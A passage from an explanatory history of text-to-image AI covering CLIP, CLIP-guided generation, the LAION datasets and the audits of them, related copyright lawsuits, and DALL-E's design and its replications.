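So the newer method and networks nearly tripled the old accuracy using photographs that had been public since 2014. The rest of the rise, from 31.3% to 76.2%, came with 27 times as many pairs and a much larger network. More computing power alone would probably not have been enough, since the small models were starting to overfit (memorise their training examples) after 32 passes through 15 million pairs. The newest network design was not essential either, as the second-largest ResNet version of CLIP reached 70.5%.

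### What CLIP took from earlier work

The idea of learning about images from nearby text goes back at least to 1999, when a Japanese team trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents from the accompanying pictures. The text encoder in Reed's 2016 GAN also learned by matching text with images. The formula for CLIP's loss, though not its use on images and text, also dates from 2016. It became popular in 2018 under the name InfoNCE.

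The method most similar to CLIP is ConVIRT, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) at Stanford described in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, three months before CLIP came out. Hospitals have many X-rays with a radiologist's written report but few with the labels that image classifiers need, so ConVIRT learned from the reports directly. Like CLIP, it used two encoders, compared the images and texts in a batch by cosine similarity, and applied a loss in both directions.

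| | ConVIRT | CLIP (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | About 217,000 chest X-ray cases with reports | 400 million from the web |
| Batch size | 32 | 32,768 |
| Starting point | Encoders already trained on ImageNet and clinical notes | Random weights |
| Text used | One random sentence of the report | The whole caption |
| Temperature | Fixed at 0.1 | Learned |
| Hardware and time | One GPU, about 3 days | 256 GPUs, 12 days |

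An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the form of the training task matters. A radiologist wrote descriptions of eight kinds of finding, and ConVIRT had to retrieve matching X-rays from 1,600 candidates. On average, 57.5% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. A rival model, trained on the same X-rays and reports to judge whether a single image and a single report belonged together, scored 14.5%. Its training had not required its encoders to produce embeddings that could be compared directly.

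Both teams describe CLIP as a simplified ConVIRT. OpenAI mostly removed parts of the method, because training on 400 million pairs reduces the need for pretrained weights and measures against overfitting. Its main addition was scale. Radford and colleagues wrote that small experiments such as ConVIRT had trained for days on one or two hundred thousand images, while the strongest image classifiers, which learned from hashtags or other rough labels, had trained for years of processor time on up to billions. They called scale "a crucial difference" between these two lines of work and set out to close the gap. They also deserve credit for comparing training tasks, since they might otherwise have scaled up the captioning model.

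### Three jobs in image generation

OpenAI presented CLIP as a model for recognising images. Within weeks it was also helping to make them, in three ways.

CLIP could rank generated images by how well they matched a caption. AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie* called it "essentially an art critic", and for DALL-E's results it chose the best of 512 candidates for each caption. Ranking is easy to add to any generator, but it can only choose among pictures the generator has already made.

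It could filter training data. The makers of the LAION datasets used it to throw out web images whose text didn't fit.

It could also steer a generator that knew nothing about text, and this is the use that hobbyists took up.

### Steering a generator: The Big Sleep

By January 2021 several good image generators were public, but they didn't accept text prompts. BigGAN, which DeepMind published in 2018, turns 128 random numbers and a setting for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into a picture. A user could ask for class 207, a golden retriever, but not for a golden retriever in a rowing boat.

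Ryan Murdock, a 23-year-old student of cognitive neuroscience at the University of Utah (according to Digital Trends), connected BigGAN to CLIP. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Murdock had released Deep Daze, which paired CLIP with a simpler kind of image network and made abstract smears of colour. The Big Sleep, the version with BigGAN, followed about a week later. For a prompt such as "a cat singing a sea shanty", it works like this:

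1. CLIP's text encoder computes the embedding of the prompt. This happens only once.
2. The program picks a random input for BigGAN, and BigGAN makes a picture from it. The picture has nothing to do with the prompt yet.
3. CLIP's image encoder computes the picture's embedding, and the program calculates its cosine similarity with the prompt.
4. The program works out how a slight change to each number in BigGAN's input would change that similarity. Calculus makes it possible to trace the effect of a small change through both networks. The resulting list of effects is the gradient.
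5. It changes every input number a little in the direction that raises the similarity, and returns to BigGAN for a new picture.

After some hundreds of rounds, the picture begins to look like the prompt. *FuseDream* (2021), a later refinement of the method, puts the aim in one line, with T for the text, ξ for the generator's input and g(ξ) for the picture it produces:

max over ξ of s_CLIP(T, g(ξ))

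Steering uses the same calculus as training, but it changes only the input and leaves the weights of both networks fixed, so it needs no training data or training run. The generator keeps the search among images that look at least roughly natural. If the program changed the pixels directly, it could raise the score with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, an account of the art scene that grew up around the method, compared CLIP to a "natural language steering wheel". Google's DeepDream had used the same trick in 2015, changing images step by step to suit a classifier, and produced its famous landscapes full of dogs' faces. But a classifier can only steer towards the classes it was trained on, while CLIP can steer towards nearly anything people write in captions.

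### VQGAN+CLIP

In April 2021 Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer, released notebooks that replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator. Murdock had built something very similar at about the same time but didn't release it. VQGAN's input is a grid of codes, each of which mainly affects one patch of the picture. That gives the search much finer control than BigGAN's single list of numbers for the whole image.

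Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe two additions that made the results more coherent. The gradient from a single picture is noisy, so in each round the program makes many altered copies of the picture. It crops them at random, flips some, shifts their colours and adds noise, and then averages CLIP's verdict over all of them. A cathedral is still a cathedral after such changes, while an accidental pattern of pixels usually loses its effect. The second addition is a small penalty on large values in the grid z:

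loss = L_CLIP + α · (average of z²)

L_CLIP measures the distance between the embeddings of the prompt and the picture, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, patches of stray texture tended to remain. The standard run took 400 rounds. A user could edit an existing photograph by starting the search from it instead of from noise.

The pictures were rarely realistic, but they could imitate artists' styles well. Crowson and colleagues made six images in the styles of six well-known artists and ran each through Google's reverse image search. Every time, the closest match was a real painting by that artist. CLIP had learned from captions on the web to connect a name like Turner with the artist's style.

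The team also asked people to rate how well images matched twelve prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6. The public version of OpenAI's GLIDE got 3.3 with CLIP's help and 2.3 without, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, got 2.7. Raters saw the best of five attempts from the other models, but not from VQGAN+CLIP. However, the team chose the prompts based on experience with these models, and several were for the kind of art their method did well. Their conclusion that it outperforms "DALL-E and GLIDE" also goes too far, because they tested only much smaller models after OpenAI refused them access to the full ones.

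Hobbyists could run these tools on a GPU that Google lent out for free through Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, because the two networks together had only 227 million parameters, about a fiftieth of DALL-E's. Jack Morris, then a doctoral student at Cornell, described how artists organised on Twitter, GitHub and Discord to improve and share the notebooks. They found that adding "trending on artstation" to a prompt, after a website for digital art, changed the look of the picture. Some stopped a run halfway, painted over a part they disliked, and let the program continue from there. By early 2022 more than a dozen commercial apps offered the method, and Crowson and colleagues counted over 10 million uses.

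None of these people had trained a model on image-caption pairs. They combined existing generators and a search method known from DeepDream with one new component, CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs. Morris similarly argued in 2022 that high-resolution generated images were not new, and that the missing piece was a way to control them with text. This fits the idea of an overhang rather well, although exploiting it required CLIP, which itself came from a large training run at OpenAI.

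### Where steering failed

In *Painting with words*, a history of these tools, jakedahn recalls that Deep Daze's images were never quite legible and that The Big Sleep's were often hard to make out, "full of weird artifacts and error". VQGAN+CLIP was a clear improvement, but it still tended to scatter unwanted copies of an object across the picture.

Some of the trouble came from the generators, because CLIP can only steer a generator toward images it is able to draw. *Generating images from caption and vice versa via CLIP-Guided Generative Latent Space* (2021) used CLIP to steer several GANs, with an evolutionary search instead of gradients. The images combined the right elements when the prompt described the kind of images the GAN had been trained on.

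CLIP's errors also do more damage when it steers a search for an image than when it ranks finished ones. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), a paper on search methods that used CLIP as a test case, repeats a warning that CLIP's scores are not always accurate. When CLIP ranks 512 finished pictures, a wrong score leads at worst to a mediocre choice. But a search that spends hundreds of rounds raising the score will find images that CLIP scores too highly, if any are within reach. CLIP's scores also barely distinguish a white car from a red one, so they do little to steer the search towards putting each colour on the right object.

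The method was also slow, because every picture needed its own search. On a V100, a common data-centre GPU of the time, VQGAN+CLIP took 188 seconds per picture, compared with 16 for minDALL-E and 10 for the public GLIDE. On the older GPU that Colab offered for free, VQGAN+CLIP took more than 15 minutes. Training minDALL-E took 792 GPU-hours, but after about 16,000 pictures it had used less GPU time than VQGAN+CLIP, even including training. Making 10 million pictures with VQGAN+CLIP on a V100 would take over 500,000 GPU-hours, roughly seven times as many as training CLIP.

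## LAION: an open dataset built from Common Crawl

An image generator trained on captions doesn't need a separate search for every picture, but in the summer of 2021 hardly anyone outside a few companies had enough image-caption pairs to train a good one. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) put the largest open collections at around 10 million pairs, which was enough for "exciting models" but not for the best performance.

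LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit association, released LAION-400M, with 413 million English image-caption pairs, in August 2021, and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs in many languages, in March 2022. Both are lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites.

### Volunteers, donors and small machines

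The project grew out of online efforts to copy DALL-E, organised around a free program called DALLE-pytorch. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, co-founded LAION. Volunteers ran the collecting software on rented machines, with help from a Reddit community of data hoarders. In the announcement, Schuhmann also thanked friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with".

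Two small companies, Doodlebot and Gentec Data, sponsored LAION-400M, and LAION asked the public to donate money or computing time. Doodlebot, Hugging Face and Stability AI helped fund LAION-5B. Stability AI had an interest in the data, since it released Stable Diffusion five months after LAION-5B came out.

LAION said it built an open dataset because the existing ones were private. OpenAI had published the CLIP model but not its data, and Google had released neither the data nor the models for ALIGN and its successor BASIC, which used 6.6 billion pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues complained in *LAION-5B* (2022) that this had concentrated research on such models in a few industrial labs. They also wanted outsiders to be able to examine a dataset of this size for the first time. LAION later had to withdraw the dataset because of what outsiders found in it.

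### One picture through the pipeline

One of the pairs in LAION-5B is a picture of an armchair that looks like an apple, with the caption "Green Apple Chair". Suppose it came from an online shop. It would have passed through these steps:

1. Common Crawl visits the shop's page and archives it. A recent monthly snapshot covers about 3 billion pages and takes up roughly 300 terabytes. Common Crawl also publishes smaller metadata files, which list the links and image tags of each page. LAION's program reads only these files and picks out every image tag that has alt-text.
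2. A language detector sorts the text into English, another language, or no clear language. "Green Apple Chair" could plausibly count as English or as unclear, because many product names are too short for the detector.
3. The picture's address goes into a database, which holds about 500 million addresses at any time.
4. A small rented machine takes a batch of 10,000 addresses from the database and downloads the pictures.
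5. The program drops any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It also drops duplicates and files that are very large or might be malicious.
6. CLIP computes one embedding for the picture and one for the text. If the text is English, the pair needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. For all other text, the program uses a multilingual version of CLIP, and the pair needs 0.26.
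7. The program saves the address, the text, the picture's dimensions and the similarity. It adds two scores that estimate how likely the picture is to be pornographic and to carry a watermark.

CLIP's scores for good captions tend to be only around 0.3 on a scale that goes up to 1, so a cutoff of 0.28 is stricter than it sounds. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann's team tried several cutoffs and looked at the results. They found that 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed acceptable, but chose 0.3 to be careful. LAION-5B used 0.28.

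The CLIP step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages (most commonly Russian), and 1.27 billion have text whose language is unclear. LAION kept about one candidate in nine, while Google had kept one in 1,500 for CC3M.

Despite the looser selection, the team found only three bad captions when it checked 3,456 pairs from LAION-400M by hand. That is a much better result than CC12M's, where 76.6% of captions were good, but the standard must have been much more lenient. Typical captions in LAION-5B include "sun snow dog" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image". They name things that are in the picture, which is all that CLIP can check, but a person would hardly describe the picture that way.

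### How long the download took

LAION used about 300 machines to download images. Each had two processor cores and one gigabyte of memory, less than an ordinary phone has, and processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together they processed between 290 and 430 million links a day. At this rate, 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

This estimate agrees with CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, which dates the downloads to the second half of 2021.

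The cost was also modest. Fifty billion links make 5 million batches, or about 0.8 to 1.25 million machine-hours. At a hypothetical price of one cent per machine-hour, the whole download would cost around $10,000. Running CLIP takes a GPU, but not a large cluster. Schuhmann reported that one gaming card, supplied by 100 downloading machines, could add up to 25 million pairs a day. At that rate, 5.85 billion pairs would take a single card 234 days, or about 5,600 GPU-hours, compared with the 74,000 GPU-hours used to train the best version of CLIP.

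LAION published a tool for downloading the images on its finished list. One ordinary server could download 100 million of them in 20 hours, so a university group could have all of LAION-400M in about three and a half days.

Some of the pages behind LAION-400M dated back to 2014, and collecting the pairs cost so little that money was clearly not the obstacle to doing it earlier. However, LAION's cheap method of separating good pairs from bad depended on CLIP, which was not released until January 2021.

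### An open dataset that depends on closed data

LAION filtered LAION-5B with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions using 400 million pairs it never released. Although the captions in LAION-5B are public, nobody outside OpenAI can fully trace why the filter kept one pair and dropped another. Any flaws in what CLIP had learned also affected the selection.

The CLIP filter probably discarded some good pairs because their subjects were rare in CLIP's training data. A correct caption that names a rare beetle, for example, will score poorly if that data seldom included the beetle's name. OpenAI collected the data with search queries from English sources, so subjects that English speakers seldom write about were at a disadvantage. The multilingual model was trained to imitate CLIP's English embeddings, so it probably didn't correct this.

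The filter also let through errors that CLIP cannot detect. For example, a photograph of a white car with a caption describing a red one would probably pass. A generator trained on such pairs learns to match colour words with the wrong colours. This may have contributed to the mixed-up colours of the 2022 models, but nobody has shown that it did, and there are other likely causes.

CLIP is also too sensitive to writing inside pictures. In 2021 OpenAI found that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it. A picture that contains the words of its own caption, like a book cover or a poster, therefore passes the CLIP filter more easily.

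Social stereotypes were another problem. *Multimodal datasets*, a 2021 audit by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, tested CLIP on an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave a higher score to a caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit than to one that called her an astronaut.

LAION's other tools would not reliably catch what the first filter missed, because they used the same CLIP embeddings. These tools were a detector for pornography, a detector for other disturbing content, and the program that selected LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of good-looking pictures later used to train Stable Diffusion.

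LAION could in principle have built its dataset without CLIP, as Google had with ALIGN and Xu's team at Meta later did. But in 2021 the CLIP filter was easy to run and gave clean-looking results, and OpenAI hadn't published its query list.

### Models trained on the open pairs

LAION first tested the dataset on a small scale. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) trained DALLE-pytorch on about 7.2 million of the pairs, in a single pass on one gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They generated 128 pictures for each caption, used CLIP to choose the best eight, and judged the samples to be of "sufficient quality". The test shows that a generator could learn something from the pairs, but not how good the pairs were compared with OpenAI's.

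LAION's researchers ran a better test by training CLIP's network designs on LAION-400M, which was about as large as OpenAI's dataset. They used a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, rounded to whole percentages.

| Image encoder | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | 63% | 63% |
| Medium (ViT-B/16) | 68% | 67% |
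| Large (ViT-L/14) | 76% | 73% |

The small model did equally well when trained on either dataset, and the large one did about three points worse when trained on LAION's. When the team trained the small model on LAION-5B's 2.3 billion English pairs instead, it reached 66%. Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that their models "match or come close to" OpenAI's, which seems fair.

Still, LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the training data for CLIP's replacement, so the result is not independent evidence that anyone could have done this with Common Crawl alone. Later work at Meta is better evidence. Xu and colleagues used a list of query words to select 400 million pairs, and a medium-sized model trained on them reached 70.8%, almost four points more than the one trained on LAION-400M. Both datasets came from Common Crawl, so selecting pairs with CLIP seems to have worked less well than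 selecting them with a list of words.

Part of the gap may come from the test, because ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. The query list also included WordNet's entries, so Meta's model was trained on many of the subjects in the test, while LAION took whatever subjects appeared on the web.

### Which generators used it

Several of the best-known image generators of 2022 trained on LAION's pairs:

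- The researchers behind latent diffusion trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M.
- VQ-Diffusion, a smaller research model, used LAION-400M as well.
- Google trained Imagen on LAION-400M together with about 460 million private pairs.
- Google's Parti also combined LAION-400M with private data.
- Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-5B's English pairs, then on subsets with high-resolution and good-looking pictures.

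OpenAI used its own collection for DALL-E 2, and Midjourney has not published a list of its training data.

Google used LAION-400M even though it already had ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs, so the open pairs were a convenient addition. The latent diffusion team had no comparable collection, and without LAION it would have had to build one or settle for about 12 million pairs.

Schuhmann and colleagues called LAION-5B unfinished and recommended it only for academic research. They warned against putting models trained on it into products without carefully studying how those models behave.

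### What the audits found

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published an audit of LAION-400M within two months of its release. Using LAION's search page, they found pornography, images of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. Harmless search terms related to women often returned sexual images.

The CLIP filter does not prevent this. Pornographic sites put keywords in their alt-text to attract search engines, and a pair scores highly if the keywords fit the picture. LAION labelled pictures that seemed pornographic so that users could leave them out, but the labels were unreliable. In the team's hand-checked sample of 3,456 pairs, the labelling program missed eight of the 12 pornographic pictures. Schuhmann considered the overall rate too low to be an issue. But in a dataset of 413 million pairs, eight in 3,456 would mean nearly a million unlabelled pornographic pictures, though a count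 of eight allows only a rough estimate.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), by Birhane and another group of colleagues, compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from the English part of LAION-5B and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the newer, larger set. In September 2022, Ars Technica reported that an artist had found private photographs from their own medical file in LAION-5B.

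The most serious finding about LAION-5B came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, reported that the dataset linked to suspected child sexual abuse material. Thiel used LAION's own pornography scores to select suspicious entries, then used software to compare the linked pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The method mainly finds images that the authorities already know and that are still online, so the true number was probably higher.

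LAION had tried to keep such material out. For LAION-400M, the program used CLIP to flag pictures that might be pornographic, then dropped any flagged picture whose text or content suggested a child. Schuhmann described this as very conservative because it threw out many harmless pictures. But the second check covered only pictures flagged by the first, which had missed eight pictures out of 12.

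LAION took both datasets offline within days of the report. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. Using lists of known addresses and image fingerprints from child-protection organisations, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. A stricter version also leaves out most of the other pornography. Neither version affects copies of the old list already downloaded or models already trained on it.

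### Kneschke v LAION: copying a picture to check its caption

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg in 2023 because LAION had downloaded one of his photographs while building LAION-5B. LAION never published the photograph. The case is about the temporary copy LAION made so that CLIP could compare the picture with its text.

German law allows people to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that extracts information) in two relevant situations. Anyone may do it with lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out, and for works on the web the opt-out must be machine-readable. Non-commercial research organisations may do it for scientific research. The agency that offered Kneschke's picture had banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", but only in a sentence on its website.

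The regional court dismissed the case in September 2024 on scientific research grounds. The higher court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025 and accepted both of LAION's defences. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the higher court's press release, explains that Kneschke could rely on the agency's ban, but that the ban was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. The court also held that building the dataset was research, even though companies could use it, because no company had a decisive influence on LAION.

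The lower court had leaned toward the opposite view on the opt-out, according to Grünecker's law firm commentary *AI and Copyright* (2025). The answer may also differ for newer downloads, because the appeal ruling concerned what was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, and today's language models can easily read an ordinary sentence.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. As Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported, Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produces information about whether the picture and text match. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense, so the dispute is about whether an exception covers it.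 The court may refer questions to the European Court of Justice, which would delay a final answer. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the court will announce its decision on 17 December.

None of this settles whether a company may train an image generator on the pictures. The Hamburg courts ruled only on making the dataset.

### Getty Images v Stability AI: is a model a copy?

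Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty claimed that the first version of Stable Diffusion had been trained on 12 million pictures and videos from Getty's websites, including 7.3 million copyright works. Stability replied that any training had happened outside the United Kingdom and that it had not reproduced substantial parts of Getty's works.

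Getty dropped its claim about training near the end of the trial in June 2025, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The English court therefore never decided whether training on the pictures was lawful.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Under British law, it can be unlawful to import an article that is an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model can count as one (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected the claim because she found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's pictures.

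Getty won only on a narrow trade mark point, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. The model must have learned these from watermarked previews in the training data.

The judge let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty now argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If that is right, importing a model could be unlawful because of how its developer made it, even if no picture can be recovered from it. The Court of Appeal hearing is set for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty is also suing Stability in northern California, where the territorial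 limits of UK law aren't an obstacle.

### Andersen v Stability AI: the artists' case

The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California in January 2023. They later added more artists as plaintiffs and Runway as a defendant. They argue that the companies used LAION's links to copy their works and train the models, and that the models contain those works in compressed form. The companies deny that the models store the pictures, and point out that the output usually doesn't resemble any particular work by the artists.

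In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint but let the artists revise it. In August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims to go forward and dismissed several others, including claims about the removal of copyright information. At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. Orrick therefore did not decide whether the models contain copies or whether training is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

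The artists could cite a remark by Stability's chief executive, who had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. This can't be literally true of every picture, because two gigabytes divided among roughly 2 billion images leaves about one byte for each, only enough to store a single letter.

A model can still memorise a few pictures if they appear often enough in its training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most frequently repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, prompted the model with their captions, and recovered near-copies of about a hundred. LAION's deduplication made such repetition more likely because it treated the same picture and caption as a new pair whenever the picture appeared at a different web address.

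## DALL-E and Parti: generating images as sequences of tokens

The first DALL-E generated a picture much as a language model generates a sentence. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call such models autoregressive. By 2020, large autoregressive transformers had given impressive results on text, and some on images and music. Ramesh and colleagues wanted to use one to generate images from text, so they needed a way to represent a picture as a short sequence of tokens.

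### Turning a picture into 1,024 tokens

A 256 by 256 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. A transformer could in principle predict them one at a time, but it compares each position in a sequence with the earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. Neighbouring pixels are also nearly alike, and a model trained to predict them uses much of its capacity on fine texture instead of the shapes that make an object recognisable.

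DALL-E's first stage therefore compresses the picture with a discrete autoencoder. This is a pair of networks that share a codebook of 8,192 entries:

1. The encoder reduces the picture to a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell stands for a patch of about 8 by 8 pixels.
2. For each cell, the encoder picks the codebook entry that fits best. The number of that entry is the image token.
3. The decoder turns the grid of tokens back into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

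Training adjusts both networks so that the output image resembles the input image. This stage does not use the captions.

The grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, so the sequence is 192 times shorter than the image's 196,608 pixel values. Storage shrinks less, by a factor of about 118, because each token is a choice among 8,192 entries and takes 13 bits, while a pixel value takes 8. The tokens take up 1,664 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes for the pixels.

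Picking a single entry from a list makes the encoder hard to train. A tiny change to the encoder's weights usually leaves the choice the same, so training can't use calculus to work out which way to change them. Ramesh and colleagues let the encoder produce a weighted mixture of entries at first, then gradually sharpened the mixture until one entry dominated.

The compression loses detail. In Ramesh and colleagues' reconstructions, the main objects stay recognisable, but the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shop front and the thin lines of a drawing are blurred or distorted. The second stage cannot restore the lost detail because its output passes through the same decoder.

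### Predicting the tokens

The second stage is the 12-billion-parameter transformer. For each training pair, a program writes the caption as up to 256 text tokens and puts the 1,024 image tokens after them. The transformer learns to predict every token from the ones before it. With y for the caption and z₁ to z₁₀₂₄ for the image tokens, the probability it gives to a picture is a product of 1,024 predictions:

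p(z | y) = p(z₁ | y) · p(z₂ | y, z₁) · … · p(z₁₀₂₄ | y, z₁, …, z₁₀₂₃)

Training lowers the average penalty over the tokens, which is −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A model that guesses uniformly among the 8,192 possible image tokens has a penalty of ln 8,192, or about 9.0, per image token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 has a penalty of 3.9. Ramesh and colleagues cared mainly about the images, so they gave the image tokens seven eighths of the weight and the text tokens one eighth.

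To generate a picture, a user supplies only the caption. The transformer computes a probability for each of the 8,192 possible first tokens, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the sequence and repeats the process, row by row, until the grid is full. The decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Because the draws are random, the same caption gives a different picture each time.

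A user can also supply the first part of the picture. Ramesh and colleagues fixed the top 15 rows of tokens to those of a cat photograph and gave the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". DALL-E sometimes completed the grid with a sketch of a similar cat, although it was not trained specifically for such conversions. Earlier researchers had built special models for them.

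Almost all of these parts already existed. The transformer and the method of compressing images into tokens, then predicting the tokens with a second model, both date from 2017.

### From 3.3 million to 250 million pairs

Ramesh and colleagues hypothesized that dataset and model size were limiting the field. To test this, they increased their training data from the 3.3 million image-caption pairs of CC3M to 250 million and made the transformer ten times larger than in their early experiments.

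The final training run used 1,024 GPUs and made 430,000 updates with 1,024 pairs each. It processed 440 million pairs in total, counting repeats, so it used each pair in the dataset less than twice on average. The model showed no sign of overfitting. On CC3M, the same run would have repeated every pair more than 130 times, and a 12-billion-parameter model would quite likely have started to memorise them.

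The result fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it. Ramesh and colleagues increased data and model size together and reported no experiment that changed only one of them. They also compared DALL-E with GANs trained on MS-COCO rather than on the 250 million pairs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of switching to a transformer.

### What scale required

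Ramesh and colleagues called 16-bit training the most challenging part of the project. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory they need and speeds up arithmetic, but anything well below 0.00000006 rounds to zero. In DALL-E, the gradients (the numbers used to adjust each weight) got smaller from the earlier layers to the later ones. Above a billion parameters, many gradients rounded to zero, a problem called underflow, and training broke down.

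The usual remedy is to multiply all gradients by one large factor and divide by it afterwards. DALL-E's gradients varied too much in size for this, since a factor large enough for the smallest ones made the largest overflow. The team therefore gave each of the network's 128 blocks its own factor. The program raised each factor slowly as long as no overflow occurred, and lowered it after an overflow.

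Two other problems came from the size of the model:

- The weights took up 24 gigabytes and each GPU had only 16, so the team split them among the eight GPUs in each machine.
- After every batch, 128 machines had to average their gradients over a fairly slow network. The team approximated each large table of gradients by the product of two narrow ones, G ≈ PQᵀ, and sent only P and Q. This cut the traffic by about 86%. Each machine kept a record of what the approximation had left out and added it to the next batch's gradients.

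A lab with enough image-caption pairs and GPUs still had to solve these problems before it could use that data and hardware. They were numerical engineering problems, though, and another team soon solved the hardest one in a different way.

### The best of 512

In a human evaluation on 1,000 captions, DALL-E's images beat DF-GAN's 90.0% of the time for realism and 93.3% of the time for matching the caption. A CLIP-type model had picked each DALL-E image as the best of 512.

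The automatic scores improved as the number of candidates grew to 32, but improved little after that. Generating 32 candidates instead of 512 therefore gave most of the benefit with a sixteenth of the computation. At 512 candidates, the transformer had to predict more than half a million tokens for each picture in the test.

Selecting images with CLIP also makes it harder to tell what the transformer learned by itself. For the prompt about a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL-E sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. With enough attempts, an image may have the right arrangement by luck, although CLIP is not very reliable at matching properties to objects.

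### Three replications

OpenAI did not release DALL-E's transformer, but described it in enough detail for others to build their own. In *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented a Chinese-language model from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and a Beijing research institute, and said they had arrived at the idea independently. Volunteers built DALL-E mini during a programming event and described it in Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*. The Russian bank Sber trained two versions for Russian prompts, which Sber AI described in *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*.

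| Model | Date | Parameters | Pairs | Hardware for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million | 1,024 GPUs |
| CogView | May 2021 | 4 billion | 30 million | 512 GPUs |
| DALL-E mini | July 2021 | 0.4 billion | about 15 million | One 8-core TPU for 3 days |
| ruDALL-E Malevich | November 2021 | 1.3 billion | 120 million | 3,904 GPU-days |
| ruDALL-E Kandinsky | 2021 | 12 billion | 120 million | 20,352 GPU-days |

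**CogView** used the same 32 by 32 token grid and codebook size as DALL-E. Its image-caption pairs came mostly from professional image websites, along with CC3M, news pictures, Alibaba's shop listings and image searches. About half of the captions were originally in English, and the team machine-translated them into Chinese.

Ding and colleagues also found that training an ordinary transformer of this size in 16 bits collapsed within 1,000 steps, because some numbers grew too large to store. They described OpenAI's solution as tolerating the problem, and tried to prevent it instead. They added a step at the end of each block that brings the numbers back to a normal range, and rearranged two calculations to keep the intermediate results small.

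CogView ranked its pictures without CLIP. Brief retraining with the order reversed taught the model to predict the caption from the image tokens. The system then generated 60 pictures per prompt and kept the one from which the original caption was easiest to predict.

In a human test, 59 raters compared five pictures for each of 50 captions: one from CogView, one from each of three GANs, and the real photograph as reconstructed by CogView's tokenizer. They chose the photograph as best 59.5% of the time and CogView's picture 37.0% of the time, which leaves about 3.5% for the three GANs together. The tokenizer blurred the photograph, which probably helped CogView but can't explain its margin over the GANs.

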